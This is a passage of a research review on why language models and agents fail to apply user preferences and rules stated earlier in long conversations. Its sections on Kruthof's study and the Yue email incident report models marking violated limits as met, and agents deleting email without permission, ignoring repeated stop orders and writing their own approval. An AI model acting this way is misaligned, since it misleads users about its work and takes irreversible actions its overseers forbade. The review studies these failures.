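| 300 turns (103,000 tokens) | 8 | 55 | 7 | 32 |

Without the reminder, compliance collapsed within five turns, or only about a thousand tokens. With the reminder, Claude 3 Sonnet followed the preference 99% of the time at the same distance. It could only have learned the preference from the transcript, so the information was still available to it. The reminder helped less in much longer conversations, probably because the model also had trouble finding the preference.

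Zhao and colleagues also sorted the failures by type. Without a reminder, most were generic recommendations that showed no sign of taking the preference into account. Reminders and similar prompts made these less common, but other errors appeared. Some replies acknowledged the preference and then contradicted it, and others invented a preference the user had never expressed.

Adding more preferences to the conversation made Claude 3 Sonnet more likely to follow the first one, even when the new ones were about other topics. This is some evidence against a simple version of attention dilution, in which each added preference competes with the first. Zhao and colleagues suggest that having several preferences makes the model more likely to treat all of them as limits on its answers.

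Training had a similar effect. The researchers trained Mistral 7B, a small open model, on replies it had given with the reminder. On topics not in the training data, the trained model followed preferences without a reminder better than the untrained model had with any of the prompts or with a search for related messages. Training with ten unrelated turns between the preference and the question also improved its results at 70 turns. Its attention to the stated preference rose by up to 4.97%, so better application and stronger attention may be partly the same thing.

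#### Newer models on the same kind of test

Zhao and colleagues also tested some models newer than the Claude 3 models, which date from 2024, but only on requests for restaurants while traveling. With ten turns between the preference and the request and no reminder, GPT-4o followed the preference 7% of the time, GPT-4.1 50%, and o3, a 2025 OpenAI model that works through a problem before it answers, 71%. With the reminder, all three scored at least 98%. After 300 turns, o3 followed the preference 5% of the time without the reminder and 43% with it.

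In *Towards Natural Personalization*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on models including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, using 100 invented users with 1,300 preferences and conversation histories of up to 247,000 tokens. Performance still fell significantly as the history grew and as users expressed their preferences less directly. Newer models are therefore better at applying recently stated preferences, but the problem remained as of GPT-5.

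### A nut allergy and a request for dessert

One example in MultiChallenge, a test from the data company Scale AI, is almost the same as the cooking conversation. A user asks where to take his girlfriend for dinner in Chicago and adds, "Btw she has nut allergies". After some talk about Italian restaurants, he asks for dessert recipes to make for her at home. A grader then checks whether any recipes contain nuts.

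*MultiChallenge* (Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) includes 113 conversations in which the last request depends on a detail the user mentioned earlier but never asks about directly. In the first round of tests, GPT-4o used the earlier detail correctly in 5.1% of these cases, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 37.3% and o1-preview in 41.5%. The other 160 conversations test whether models follow instructions from the first message, handle edits to earlier drafts, and stay consistent with their own replies.

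Conversations in the test average five turns and about 1,200 words, and scores showed no visible trend as the number of turns rose. It seems unlikely that a model lost track of the allergy in so little text. However, the test did not ask the models to state the detail, so it can't prove that they could. The scores are also low partly by design, because the researchers kept only conversations in which at least three of six leading models had failed.

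Scores have since risen sharply. In *MultiChallenge Update*, Gupta and Siegel (2026) reported that Gemini 3 Pro got 81.96% of the earlier-detail conversations right, but only 65.67% across all four categories. They had revised 54 conversations and changed the model that grades the answers, so these scores are not exactly comparable with those from 2025. A later leaderboard from Scale Labs, the company's research arm, lists OpenAI's GPT 6.1 Sol first with 81.95% across all four categories and Google's Gemini 4 Argon second with 78.70%.

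Gemini 3.1 Pro was by far the weakest model in StateTrack-Bench, but an earlier ranking on Scale Labs' *MultiChallenge* page gives it the second-highest score, 71.37%. Its 47 failures in StateTrack-Bench may therefore reflect something peculiar to that test, which is a reason to prefer the 84.4% figure that excludes Gemini.

### Breaking limits that the model has just listed

A test of research planning gives clearer evidence that a model can remember a user's limits without following them. In *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, Kruthof (2026) gave seven models 38 research briefs, each with five to eight firm limits. Over six turns, the user pressed for a more novel proposal, a stronger design or one more component. After each of the first five turns, Kruthof asked the model to restate the limits in a separate copy of the conversation.

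Every final restatement that wasn't cut off was accurate enough to pass. The conversations filled at most 6.3% of the context window, so there was little chance of forgetting. Even so, Claude Opus 4.6 judged that GPT-5.4's proposals stretched or broke at least one limit in 7.9% of conversations, and that those of Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, did so in 93.4%.

The size of the gap depends heavily on the judge. With GPT-5.4 judging, the figures were 42.1% for GPT-5.4 itself and 96.1% for Llama. Most of the failures that Claude Opus found were mild, in that the proposal stretched a limit but didn't plainly break it. Among the proposals they checked, human raters found outright violations in 36.6% of those written under pressure and 7.7% of those written in a single reply. So pressure does lead to more violations, but the highest percentages include many borderline cases.

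As instructed, the models included a checklist of the limits in their final proposals. Kruthof found 229 cases in which a model had violated a limit listed on its own checklist. The checklist marked the limit as met in 223 of these cases and flagged the violation in none.

The models broke 2.5% of prohibitions and 19.8% of resource limits. "No peanuts" is a prohibition and "keep it under $500" is a resource limit, so in a conversation like this one a model might be more likely to exceed the budget than to include peanuts. The user's requests also conflicted directly with some limits, since an extra component usually costs money. A request for a Thai menu conflicts less directly with "no peanuts", although many Thai recipes call for peanuts.

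*StateWise* (2026) tested whether better recall would lead to better compliance. The researchers trained two small open models to track which of a user's rules were still in force. Both models learned to do this almost perfectly, but neither model's compliance improved. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B, went back to following rules the user had withdrawn roughly twice as often as before.

A different kind of training, in which the models saw pairs of replies and were trained to favor the one that didn't follow a withdrawn rule, cut the error by 8 to 22 points. The trained models did better than the original models did when given a correct list of the current rules. The training made them worse at some other tasks, and following a withdrawn rule is a different mistake from neglecting a current one. Still, the result is good evidence that teaching a model to state the rules doesn't teach it to follow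 them.

### Whether a direct question is just an easier cue

A direct question about allergies may make the fact easier to retrieve than a request for a Thai menu does. The model might answer the question correctly but never have retrieved the allergy while writing the menu. If so, the failure is in retrieval rather than in application, and a good recall score only shows that the model can retrieve the fact when the user gives a strong hint.

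Much of the PrefEval evidence fits this view. The reminder contained no information about the preference, yet it raised compliance from 13% to 99% at ten turns. Multiple-choice questions also helped. At five turns, Claude 3 Sonnet picked the suitable option out of four 80% of the time, but respected the preference in only 18% of its free-form answers. Options that differ on the point at issue are a strong hint, although Guo and colleagues suspect that models sometimes pick the right option only because it looks different from the others.

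Other failures persist even when the rule has just been stated. Zhu and Yuan repeated the rule to the models after each of the 79 failures in their main test, and full compliance returned in only 49 cases. The models Kruthof tested broke limits that they listed in the same reply. Better retrieval would not have helped in either situation. The two readings may well apply to different kinds of facts. Preferences and personal details may more often need a cue, while exact counts or competing demands may cause trouble even after the model has found the rule.

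An experiment could separate them by giving the recall test and the task the same cue. Researchers would make four copies of the cooking conversation at turn 60. In the first, the user asks for the Thai menu. In the second, the user asks, "Which of the things I've told you matter for a Thai dinner menu?" In the third, the user asks for the menu and adds a general reminder to consider earlier remarks. In the fourth, the user asks for the menu and repeats the allergy remark word for word. The researchers would also need to request the menu immediately after the original remark, to find out how often the model makes the mistake without distractors.

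Suppose the model's menu in the first copy includes satay. If its answer in the second copy doesn't mention the peanut allergy, it has failed to connect the allergy with the menu, and software that asks this question before each reply might prevent the mistake. If the answer does mention the allergy, the model can retrieve the fact from the same cue but failed to act on it in the first copy. Satay in the fourth copy would be the clearest sign of a failure to act on the fact, since the model would not need to search for the allergy.

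PrefEval covers the first and third copies. Zhu and Yuan tried something like the fourth, but only on cases that had already failed. None of these studies includes the second. For personal details, the closest result to the fourth copy comes from the macaron study, *Keep It InMind*, in which GPT-5-mini failed on 16% of the requests even with the fact in its context window. This roughly measures how often the model would fail on such requests with perfect retrieval.

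## The view that the back-and-forth of conversation misleads the model

On this view, a model does well when the user gives it a set of facts in one message and badly when the same facts arrive one per turn. It answers before it has everything it needs, fills the gaps with guesses, and builds on its own answers. In the cooking conversation, this could happen if the user asked for a Thai menu and mentioned the peanut allergy two messages later. By then the chatbot would have proposed chicken satay with peanut sauce, and it might change the main course but keep the sauce.

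How far back the user stated a fact has little to do with whether the model keeps it. A wrong guess by the model can spoil a conversation of only five short turns, in which every fact is still recent.

### Splitting a task into pieces

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split tasks that models could already do into pieces they call shards. In one school math problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. The split version opens with "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" Four more messages supply the other details one at a time, including an irrelevant one about Jay's sister.

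GPT-4o proposed the splits, and the researchers checked and edited them by hand. They also discarded tasks on which models did much worse with the pieces joined together than with the original wording.

GPT-4o-mini played the user in the conversations. It saw the whole task, revealed at most one piece per message, and chose the piece that best fitted the tested model's last reply. Nobody told the tested model that more information would follow. The software scored each full answer the model gave, and the conversation ended when an answer was correct or the pieces ran out. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, the conference version of the paper, that the model's best attempt counted, which gave it an advantage over getting the task in a single message with only one try.

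The researchers used 600 tasks of six kinds and 15 models from eight developers, ranging from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They ran every task ten times in each setting, for more than 200,000 conversations in all. These are GPT-4.1's average scores out of 100:

| Task | Original message | Pieces joined in one message | One piece per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing Python functions | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
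| Writing database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Calling software tools | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Captioning tables | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Solving school math problems | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Summarizing documents with citations | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

Every model did worse on every task it attempted when the pieces came one per turn. On average, scores fell 39% from their single-message level. Strong models lost about as large a share of their score as weak ones, and the two models that reason at length before answering, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the rest.

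The middle column shows the control, in which the pieces were joined as a bulleted list in one message. Models averaged 95.1% of their original score in this condition, so nearly all of the drop came from spreading the pieces over a conversation rather than from splitting and rewording them.

The drop in reliability didn't take many turns. The researchers re-split 31 tasks into two to eight pieces, and GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini both became much less reliable with only two pieces. If early answers cause this drop, it should come within a few turns and then level off.

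Translation was an exception. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini translated a German document about as well when a user supplied it two sentences at a time as when they received it all at once. An early answer does no harm in translation because new sentences don't change the correct translation of earlier ones, whereas a new condition in a database query can change the whole query.

### Lost aptitude and lost reliability

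Laban and colleagues wanted to know whether the models had become less able or only less consistent. For each task they took the scores S₁ to S_N from N runs and calculated three numbers:

average = (S₁ + S₂ + … + S_N) / N

aptitude = 90th percentile of the scores

unreliability = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

Aptitude is how well the model does on a good run, and unreliability is the gap between a good run and a bad one. The researchers illustrate them with a model that attempts ten tasks ten times each, scoring 100 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Its average falls from 90 to 60 when the tasks arrive in pieces. That drop could come from lower aptitude, greater unreliability, or both.

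| Results over ten tasks | Average | Aptitude | Unreliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| One message: nine tasks always right, one always wrong | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| In pieces: six tasks always right, four always wrong | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| In pieces: nine tasks right in six or seven runs out of ten, one always wrong | 60 | 90 | 90 |

The real results looked more like the last row. Aptitude fell by 16% on average, unreliability rose by 112%, and good and bad runs of the same task differed by about 50 points. Minimizing the randomness in the models' word choice hardly helped, because a single different word in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

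Aptitude and unreliability are coarse measures for tasks scored only as right or wrong, which make up four of the six kinds. A model that solves such a task in two runs out of ten scores 100 on both measures, and so does a model that solves it in eight. "Lost reliability" can therefore hide a large fall in the success rate, and the average score is a better guide for a user who asks only once.

### Evidence that early answers do the damage

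In the code and math conversations, models scored 30.9 on average when they gave their first full answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when they gave it in the last fifth. The researchers sorted the conversations after the fact, so some of the gap may come from the kinds of task that lead models to answer early.

The answers also contained traces of earlier guesses. On three of the four tasks where the researchers measured length, answers grew with each attempt, and the last ones were 20% to 300% longer than answers to a single message. Even the correct Python programs were 27% longer. In one math conversation, Llama-3.1-8B answered an opening question about calories by describing four pastries that had nothing to do with the problem. It kept updating these invented pastries as the user gave the real facts, and finally gave the calories for one kind of muffin instead of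 the total the user had asked for.

Some of the failures look more like forgetting. Models often exceeded a 300-word limit on summaries in the multi-turn setting but mostly stayed within it in a single message. They also made less use of documents from the middle of the conversation. In summaries written at the eighth turn, 20% of the citations were to documents the user had just supplied, compared with 8% for those from the second or third turn.

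#### Restating everything the user has said

If the model has merely lost track of the facts, repeating them should fix the problem. Laban and colleagues tested this in two ways on the code, database, tool and math tasks. In one, the user repeated all earlier pieces in every message, which is close to pinning them. In the other, the conversation ran as before, and then the user restated everything in one final message.

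| Setting | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| Pieces joined in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One new piece per turn, with all earlier pieces repeated | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| One piece per turn, then a full restatement at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |

Repetition at every turn recovered about a third of GPT-4o-mini's loss relative to the joined message, and about a fifth of GPT-4o's. The final restatement recovered about half for both models, but ordinary software can't use this method because it can't identify the last message in advance.

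The final restatement also gives a rough way to separate forgetting from being misled. GPT-4o scored 90.9 when it received the complete list in a new conversation and 76.6 when it received the list at the end of an existing one. Every fact was in the latest message both times, so forgetting can't explain the 14-point difference. That difference is a little under half of GPT-4o's total loss of 32 points. For GPT-4o-mini, the share is a little over half.

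Forgetting accounts for at most the points that the restatement recovered, because the extra message also gave the model another attempt and signaled that the request was now complete.

Laban and colleagues advise users whose conversation has gone wrong to ask the model to list everything they have told it, then start a new conversation with that list. The new conversation contains the user's facts without the model's earlier answers.

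### The objection that models misread their users

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, accept that performance drops but dispute the explanation. Developers train chatbots to be helpful, and users dislike evasive replies, so a provisional answer to a vague request is a reasonable strategy. They attribute the drop to the model misinterpreting what the user means. For instance, when a user adds another detail without correcting the model's wrong assumption, the model may take this as approval of the assumption.

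They express this as a sum over everything the user might intend:

P(reply given conversation) = Σ P(reply given intention) × P(intention given conversation)

The first factor is the model's ability to carry out a clear request, and the second is its ability to work out what the request is. Suppose a model carries out clear requests correctly 90% of the time but identifies the right request only half the time. If every misreading leads to a wrong answer, it succeeds 45% of the time, however skilled it is. Liu and colleagues conclude that larger models won't solve the problem, because they will only get better at guessing what an average user wants. As evidence, they point out that the models in the 2025 study all kept roughly 60% of their single-message score, whatever their size. (Their paper mistakenly calls this a 60% degradation.)

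The proposed remedy puts a second model, the mediator, between the user and the chatbot. The mediator rewrites the conversation as one complete request, and the chatbot sees only that request. The mediator follows a short list of rules, which another model derives by comparing failed conversations with successful single-message versions of the same tasks. Five examples of each kind of task were enough.

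The researchers tested this on the four kinds of task with right and wrong answers, and revealed the pieces in a logical order so that a confusing order couldn't cause failures. The table gives average scores over five runs.

| Model | Full request in one message | One piece per turn | With the mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.1 | 48.5 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 |

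(The paper gives 92.7 for GPT-5.2's full-request average, but its four task scores average 91.1.)

The mediator recovered about 60% of the loss for each model. Liu and colleagues also gave GPT-4o-mini an external memory system, Mem0, which raised its score only from 53.6 to 56.5. An ordinary summary of the conversation raised it from 53.6 to 54.7. These results are good evidence that lost facts were not the main problem.

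The results support the theory about intentions less well. Liu and colleagues argue that no model could recover the necessary information because the user has left it out of the conversation. That can be true at the first turn, but by the last turn the simulated user has supplied every piece, and Laban and colleagues had shown that models do nearly as well with those pieces in one message as with the original prompt. The mediator's rules also contain little about any particular user's habits. The first rule in the published example is to collect the details that the user provided while "ignoring AI responses and speculative examples", which is what one would recommend if the chatbot's own answers were causing the trouble.

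Their criticism of the simulated user is stronger. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) presents a simulation of the same kind and includes the prompt, which describes the user as "inherently lazy" and forbids initiative. A real person who saw satay on the menu would probably object at once. Laban and colleagues believe real conversations go even worse than simulated ones, because real users change their minds and may never supply all the details. Neither side has settled this with real users.

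### Training a model to cope with its own conversation

Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) reasoned in *Found in Conversation* that if a model can solve a problem from one message, it can act as its own teacher. They trained five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on math problems in two stages.

The first stage used example conversations to teach each model to wait or ask for a missing detail, and to answer only once it had all the facts. Most of the final answers in these examples were the same model's own answers to the joined message.

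The second stage, self-distillation, used two copies of the model. The teacher received all the pieces in one message, while the student received the same pieces one per turn and wrote its own replies along the way, so its transcript contained its own habits and mistakes. To remove the effect of the conversation, training adjusted the student until, at each token of the final answer, it gave the possible next tokens nearly the same probabilities as the teacher.

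The table gives the percentage of math problems each model solved.

| Model | Joined message, before training | One piece per turn, before training | One piece per turn, after training | Last score as a share of the joined-message score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60.2 | 39.2 | 60.4 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.5 | 44.7 | 71.7 | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.0 | 58.9 | 78.7 | 93% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 82.2 | 54.4 | 77.1 | 94% |
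| Phi-4 (14B) | 89.4 | 61.2 | 82.4 | 92% |

The smallest model improved, but its joined-message score fell by 7.6 points. The others kept most of their single-message ability. After a short course of extra examples, the trained models also did much better on database queries and tool calls. Llama-3.1-8B, for instance, rose from 31.4% to 62.0% on database queries given in pieces.

The training did not enlarge the models' context window or add external memory, so they must already have had access to the facts and the skill to use them. They lacked a suitable way of handling a conversation. The evidence is strong for small models on short problems, but nobody has shown that the same training closes the gap in a large commercial model.

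The training corrected more than premature answering. For Llama-3.1-8B, the first stage raised the score from 44.7% to 55.6%, and the second, self-distillation, raised it to 71.7%. The score reached only 60.0% when the second stage used ready-made replies instead of the model's own. The model apparently needed training to answer correctly after its own earlier messages.

Before training, Llama-3.1-8B also made the opposite mistake, giving no answer in 22.2% of conversations even after the user had supplied all the information. Training cut this to 3.3%.

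A system prompt that tells the model to wait does not reliably improve its score. Such a prompt lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score from 44.7% to 31.3% but raised Phi-4's from 61.2% to 67.9%.

### Models from GPT-5 onward

Newer models still have the problem. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that Laban's team repeated the six tasks with models from GPT-5 onward and found an average drop of 33%, down from 39%. Some of the models lost only 10% to 20% on Python, but in tests by Liu and colleagues, GPT-5.2's Python score fell by more than half, from 83.2 to 39.4. The size of the drop evidently depends a good deal on how researchers run the conversation.

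*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026), a November paper that Laban co-wrote, comes closest to isolating the cause in a recent model. GPT-5.4-mini was given 107 database tasks, each split over several messages, and solved 56.1% of them with the full transcript. It solved 69.2% when the researchers deleted its earlier replies but kept the user's messages as they were, and 63.6% when they joined the user's messages into one. So the facts were no harder to use when spread over several messages, as long as the model's earlier replies were gone. However, the difference between 69.2% and 63.6% is only six tasks, and all three scores are low compared with the 2025 results for joined messages, so something else in this test must also have lowered the scores.

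Deleting replies also raised the scores of three larger models, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.6, by 8 to 18 points. The researchers had chosen those tasks because an earlier model often failed them, which probably exaggerates the benefit. None of these studies tested GPT-6 Astra.

Earlier replies can mislead a second model too. The same researchers had one model extract the user's requirements from a conversation and pass them to the chatbot. On a set of difficult math problems, the chatbot solved 60% without this help and 80% with it. When the extracting model could also see the chatbot's replies, the chatbot solved only 40%, and its score stayed below 80% even when the extracting model was told to rely only on what the user had said. Summaries did not help either. A model told simply to preserve the content wrote 340 of them, and none pointed out a mistake by the chatbot.

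Software can't safely delete everything the chatbot has said, because later replies may depend on it. When a cook writes "let's have the second one", the chatbot needs its earlier messages to identify the dish. In a simulated telephone-support task, the results of the chatbot's diagnostic checks appeared only in its own messages. With those messages removed, all three of the larger models scored zero, compared with 68% to 79% with the full transcript.

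### When the model has no guesses to build on

The tasks given in pieces differ from the peanut allergy example because the user's request stays incomplete for most of the conversation, and every piece bears on the same answer. The user states the allergy completely in one remark, which may have nothing to do with the next fifty messages.

Myung (2026), in *Quantifying Conversational Reliability of Large Language Models under Multi-Turn Interaction*, tested something closer to this. GPT-5 wrote the dialogues in advance, about a hundred for each setting, so the nine tested models had no earlier answers of their own to mislead them. In one task, a model had to report the date, time and party size of a restaurant booking. A user might ask for a table for three on April 18 at 7 pm, mention that a friend had booked for 6 pm, and then change the party size to four.

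When the user stated the booking in a single message, models got all three details right 92% to 100% of the time. In the longer dialogues, they did so 79% to 89% of the time. GPT-4o fell from 100% to 86%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 100% to 89%. The main results give a nine-model average of 86% for the longer dialogues, but an appendix gives 92%, so the drop could be about half as large as it first appears.

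Changes of mind caused the most errors, with 85% of those bookings fully correct. The figure was 86% for bookings interrupted by small talk and 91% for those with other people's reservations in the dialogue. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) describes a similar weakness in leading models, which sometimes treat things the user has dropped as still in effect. The single messages contained no revisions or distractions, so the booking comparison is less clean than the one by Laban and colleagues. Some of the errors may come from the harder wording rather than the conversation itself.

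Myung's other relevant test used a standing instruction. The user began with "From now on, always answer in at most 5 sentences", talked about unrelated things, and then asked a question that invited a long reply, such as the whole history of the Byzantine Empire. In the single-message version, the instruction came directly before a question that invited an equally long reply.

| Model | Rule and question in one message | Rule at the start of a longer dialogue |
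|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 89% |
| GPT-4o | 96% | 63% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 93% | 24% |

GPT-4o lost far more here than it did on the bookings, although the rule never changed and the model had made no wrong guess about it. Premature answering can't explain that. Either weaker attention to the rule or a failure to apply a rule the model still remembered could explain it, but Myung did not ask the models to restate the rule, which would have helped distinguish the two.

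The allergy at turn 2 is more like the five-sentence rule than the snowball problem, because the advice about knives and a leaking dishwasher contains no faulty menu for the chatbot to build on. Earlier answers would be more of a danger if the chatbot had mistakenly suggested satay at turn 40 and the user then asked at turn 60 for "something along the same lines".

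## The view that the software around the model deletes the fact

On this view, the model would have kept peanuts off the menu if it had received the remark about the allergy, but the software removed it before turn 60. The software can do this by truncation, which discards old messages, or by compaction, which replaces them with a summary. Neither can explain the failures in PrefEval, StateTrack-Bench or the tests with split tasks, because the models received the whole conversation. Deletion is a bigger danger for agents, which are models that carry out tasks by running other software. An agent that reads files, web pages or emails can fill its context window within a single task.

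### From a full transcript to a short summary

Truncation is the simpler method. If the software keeps only the last five turns, at turn 60 the model receives turns 56 to 60, which don't mention peanuts.

Compaction takes several steps. The software counts the tokens in the transcript as it grows, and steps in when

n ≥ α × L

where n is the number of tokens so far, L is the size of the context window, and α is a fraction that the developer chooses. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, put the usual trigger for coding agents at 90% to 95% of the window. With α at 0.8 and a window of 128,000 tokens, compaction would start at 102,400 tokens.

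The software then sends the transcript to a model, usually the one already doing the work, with a prompt for a summary. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reproduces two of these prompts. Under Anthropic's standard prompt, the model should include anything that would help it continue the task, such as the current state and the next steps. The prompt doesn't mention the user's rules. The Pi prompt, which an agent called OpenClaw uses, has a heading for constraints and preferences, but the model can write "(none)" there.

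Finally, the software starts a new context containing the system prompt, the summary and an instruction to continue. Rules in the system prompt carry over automatically, but a rule from one of the user's messages is lost unless the summary includes it.

These summaries are very short, and they hardly grow with the conversation. In one set of tests by Wang and colleagues, gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, reduced 10,000 tokens to 533 on average and 100,000 tokens to 631. Across all their tests at 100,000 tokens, the original was on average 182 times as long as its summary.

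### Complaints about Gemini's chat app

A chat app may start dropping messages long before the model's context window is full. Google advertises a window of up to a million tokens, or 1,500 pages, on its paid Pro and Ultra plans. In June, Simons (2026), in *Users say Gemini starts forgetting long before it's supposed to*, reported that some users found the Gemini app forgot instructions far sooner. One user estimated the real limit at about 16,000 tokens, or 25 to 30 messages. The whole cooking conversation would fit within 16,000 tokens, but a 30-message limit would cut off its first half, including the allergy.

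The estimate comes from a single user, and Google had not answered questions about it when the article appeared. A user cannot easily tell a model that ignores early messages from an app that has deleted them. However, some users said that AI Studio, another Google platform, provided the full window. If they are right, the limit is in the chat app, and the model could have handled the missing text.

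### The agent that deleted Summer Yue's email

In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent began deleting the email of Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs. OpenClaw is open-source software that lets a language model act on a user's behalf. Tom's Hardware reports that the agent was already archiving mail from other accounts when Yue told it to check one more inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She added, "don't action until I tell you to".

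Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's account. The same request had worked well on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was "too huge and triggered compaction", during which the agent lost her instruction. In a screenshot of the chat, the agent runs commands to delete everything older than February 15 that isn't on a list of emails to keep. Yue asks what it is doing, then tells it to stop three times in three minutes, but it continues. She then ran to the computer hosting the agent and shut the agent down.

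It is unclear how much email was lost. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* describes thousands of messages vanishing, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete them. Yue called it a "rookie mistake" to trust the agent with her real inbox after testing it on a small one, according to Fortune (2026).

Compaction is a plausible explanation for the first deletions, but the screenshot shows only the agent's commands, so it can't confirm that the instruction was missing from the summary. Compaction also doesn't explain why the agent kept deleting after Yue ordered it to stop. The software may not have passed her messages to the model while the agent was still working through its commands.

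### Repeating the accident a hundred times

Wang and colleagues recreated the situation with an artificial inbox of 460 emails, most of them from the archive of the failed energy company Enron. The emails came to about 157,000 tokens, and the software compacted the context once it passed 100,000 tokens. The agent ran on gpt-oss-120b and used OpenClaw's compaction prompt. The user asked it to go through the inbox and suggest deletions, adding "don't act until I tell you to". A script then sent only messages such as "Keep going", none of which gave permission to delete anything.

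The researchers ran the task 20 times up to compaction, then continued each run five times, with a different wording of "keep going" each time, for 100 sessions in all. The agent deleted nothing before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails in 30 of the 100 sessions. When the script repeated the rule in the first message after compaction, the number fell to 13.

The summary still contained the rule in 25 of the 100 sessions. Deletions happened in two of these 25 sessions (8%) and in 28 of the 75 where the rule was missing (37%). This is good evidence that losing the rule made deletions more likely, but the sessions came from only 20 separate summaries, so the true rates could be quite different.

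Thirteen sessions went wrong even though the rule was repeated. In one, the agent wrote its own statement of approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the delete command at the same time, eventually removing eight emails. The summary may have contributed to such failures by changing the task as well as omitting the rule. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the user had asked for suggestions, but the summary described the job as deleting promotional and spam emails.

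The experiment also has no sessions in which the agent continued past 100,000 tokens with its full transcript. An agent might be more likely to start deleting late in a long job, so some of the 30 sessions might have gone wrong even without compaction.

### How often summaries keep a rule

For a broader test, Wang and colleagues wrote 15 standing instructions, which they call side constraints. Examples include drafting emails without sending them, using metric units, and always searching the web before answering. They inserted each one into the first user message of 150 long transcripts, introduced by "For the rest of this session". They then compacted each transcript and asked GPT-5.4 whether the compacted version still stated the constraint. GPT-5.4 and a human agreed on all 50 examples they both judged.

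Some of the transcripts showed agents using software tools, others showed agents doing web research, and the rest were real conversations with ChatGPT. Each chat transcript combined about 128 separate conversations on roughly similar topics.

The table gives the percentage of rules that survived. LLMLingua-2 is a program that shortens text by deleting individual words. The transcripts for GPT-5.4-mini were about 220,000 tokens long, and the others about 100,000.

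| Method | Tool use | Web research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the last five turns | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LLMLingua-2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemma-4-E4B, Anthropic prompt | 12.5 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, Anthropic prompt | 2.1 | 1.1 | 3.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic prompt | 18.5 | 8.4 | 1.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b, Pi prompt | 36.3 | 19.6 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic prompt | 53.7 | 26.0 | 28.3 |
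| GPT-5.4-mini, Pi prompt | 88.4 | 98.0 | 6.7 |

The paper's headline figure, an average retention of 17%, matches the mean of these 24 numbers, but this average is a poor estimate for any particular system. One method keeps only the last five turns, so it inevitably loses a rule from the first message. Without that method and LLMLingua-2, the average is 23%. GPT-5.4-mini kept 50% on average, and the three open models kept 9%.

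Most methods did worst on chat. Even GPT-5.4-mini with the Pi prompt, which kept 98% of the rules in web research, kept only 6.7% in chat. This is worrying for ordinary chatbot users, but the transcripts were an extreme case. A summary of 128 conversations by different people has no single task to describe, and the inserted rule often has little to do with any of them. One person's conversation about cooking and household repairs would be more coherent.

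#### Position, length, wording and repetition

Summaries kept rules more often when the rules came later in the transcript. With gpt-oss-120b, the Pi prompt and 100,000 tokens of tool use, the summary kept 36% of rules from the first user message, 57% from the middle one and 80% from the last. Wang and colleagues attribute this to distance from the request for a summary, which comes at the end of the transcript.

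Halving the transcript to 50,000 tokens supports their explanation. Retention rose to 59% for rules at the start and 70% for those in the middle, but for those at the end it stayed almost level at 81%. The summaries were nearly the same length in both cases, so the longer transcripts were compressed about twice as much. If compression alone caused the loss, retention should also have risen for rules at the end. At 10,000 tokens, about the length of the cooking conversation, retention in the tool-use transcripts reached roughly 90%.

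Emphasizing a rule helped to a limited extent. In the same tool-use test, gpt-oss-120b kept 24% of rules that had no introduction, 36% of those that began with "For the rest of this session", 38% of those that began with "This is an important constraint", and 37% of those that began with both. Repeating a rule in several messages also helped, but most of the gain came within ten repetitions, with little more after about 30.

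Changing the summarization prompt helped more in the chat transcripts. Wang and colleagues added a sentence to Anthropic's prompt telling the model to preserve every rule that should govern later replies. The share of rules kept rose from 1.3% to 24.8% for gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3% to 37.6% for Qwen3-30B-A3B. A separate small model that collected rules from the user's messages kept about 90%.

#### Rules that people had written themselves

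The 15 rules were artificial, so the researchers also collected 126 real ones from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report problems. In one, a person reporting a problem asked the programmer to ignore certain error messages. Each rule came at the start of a coding agent's transcript of about 104,000 tokens, and the agent had worked with the rule in its context.

No method kept more than 28.6% of these rules. Keeping only the last five turns preserved 17.5% of them, because some agents had restated the rule as they worked.

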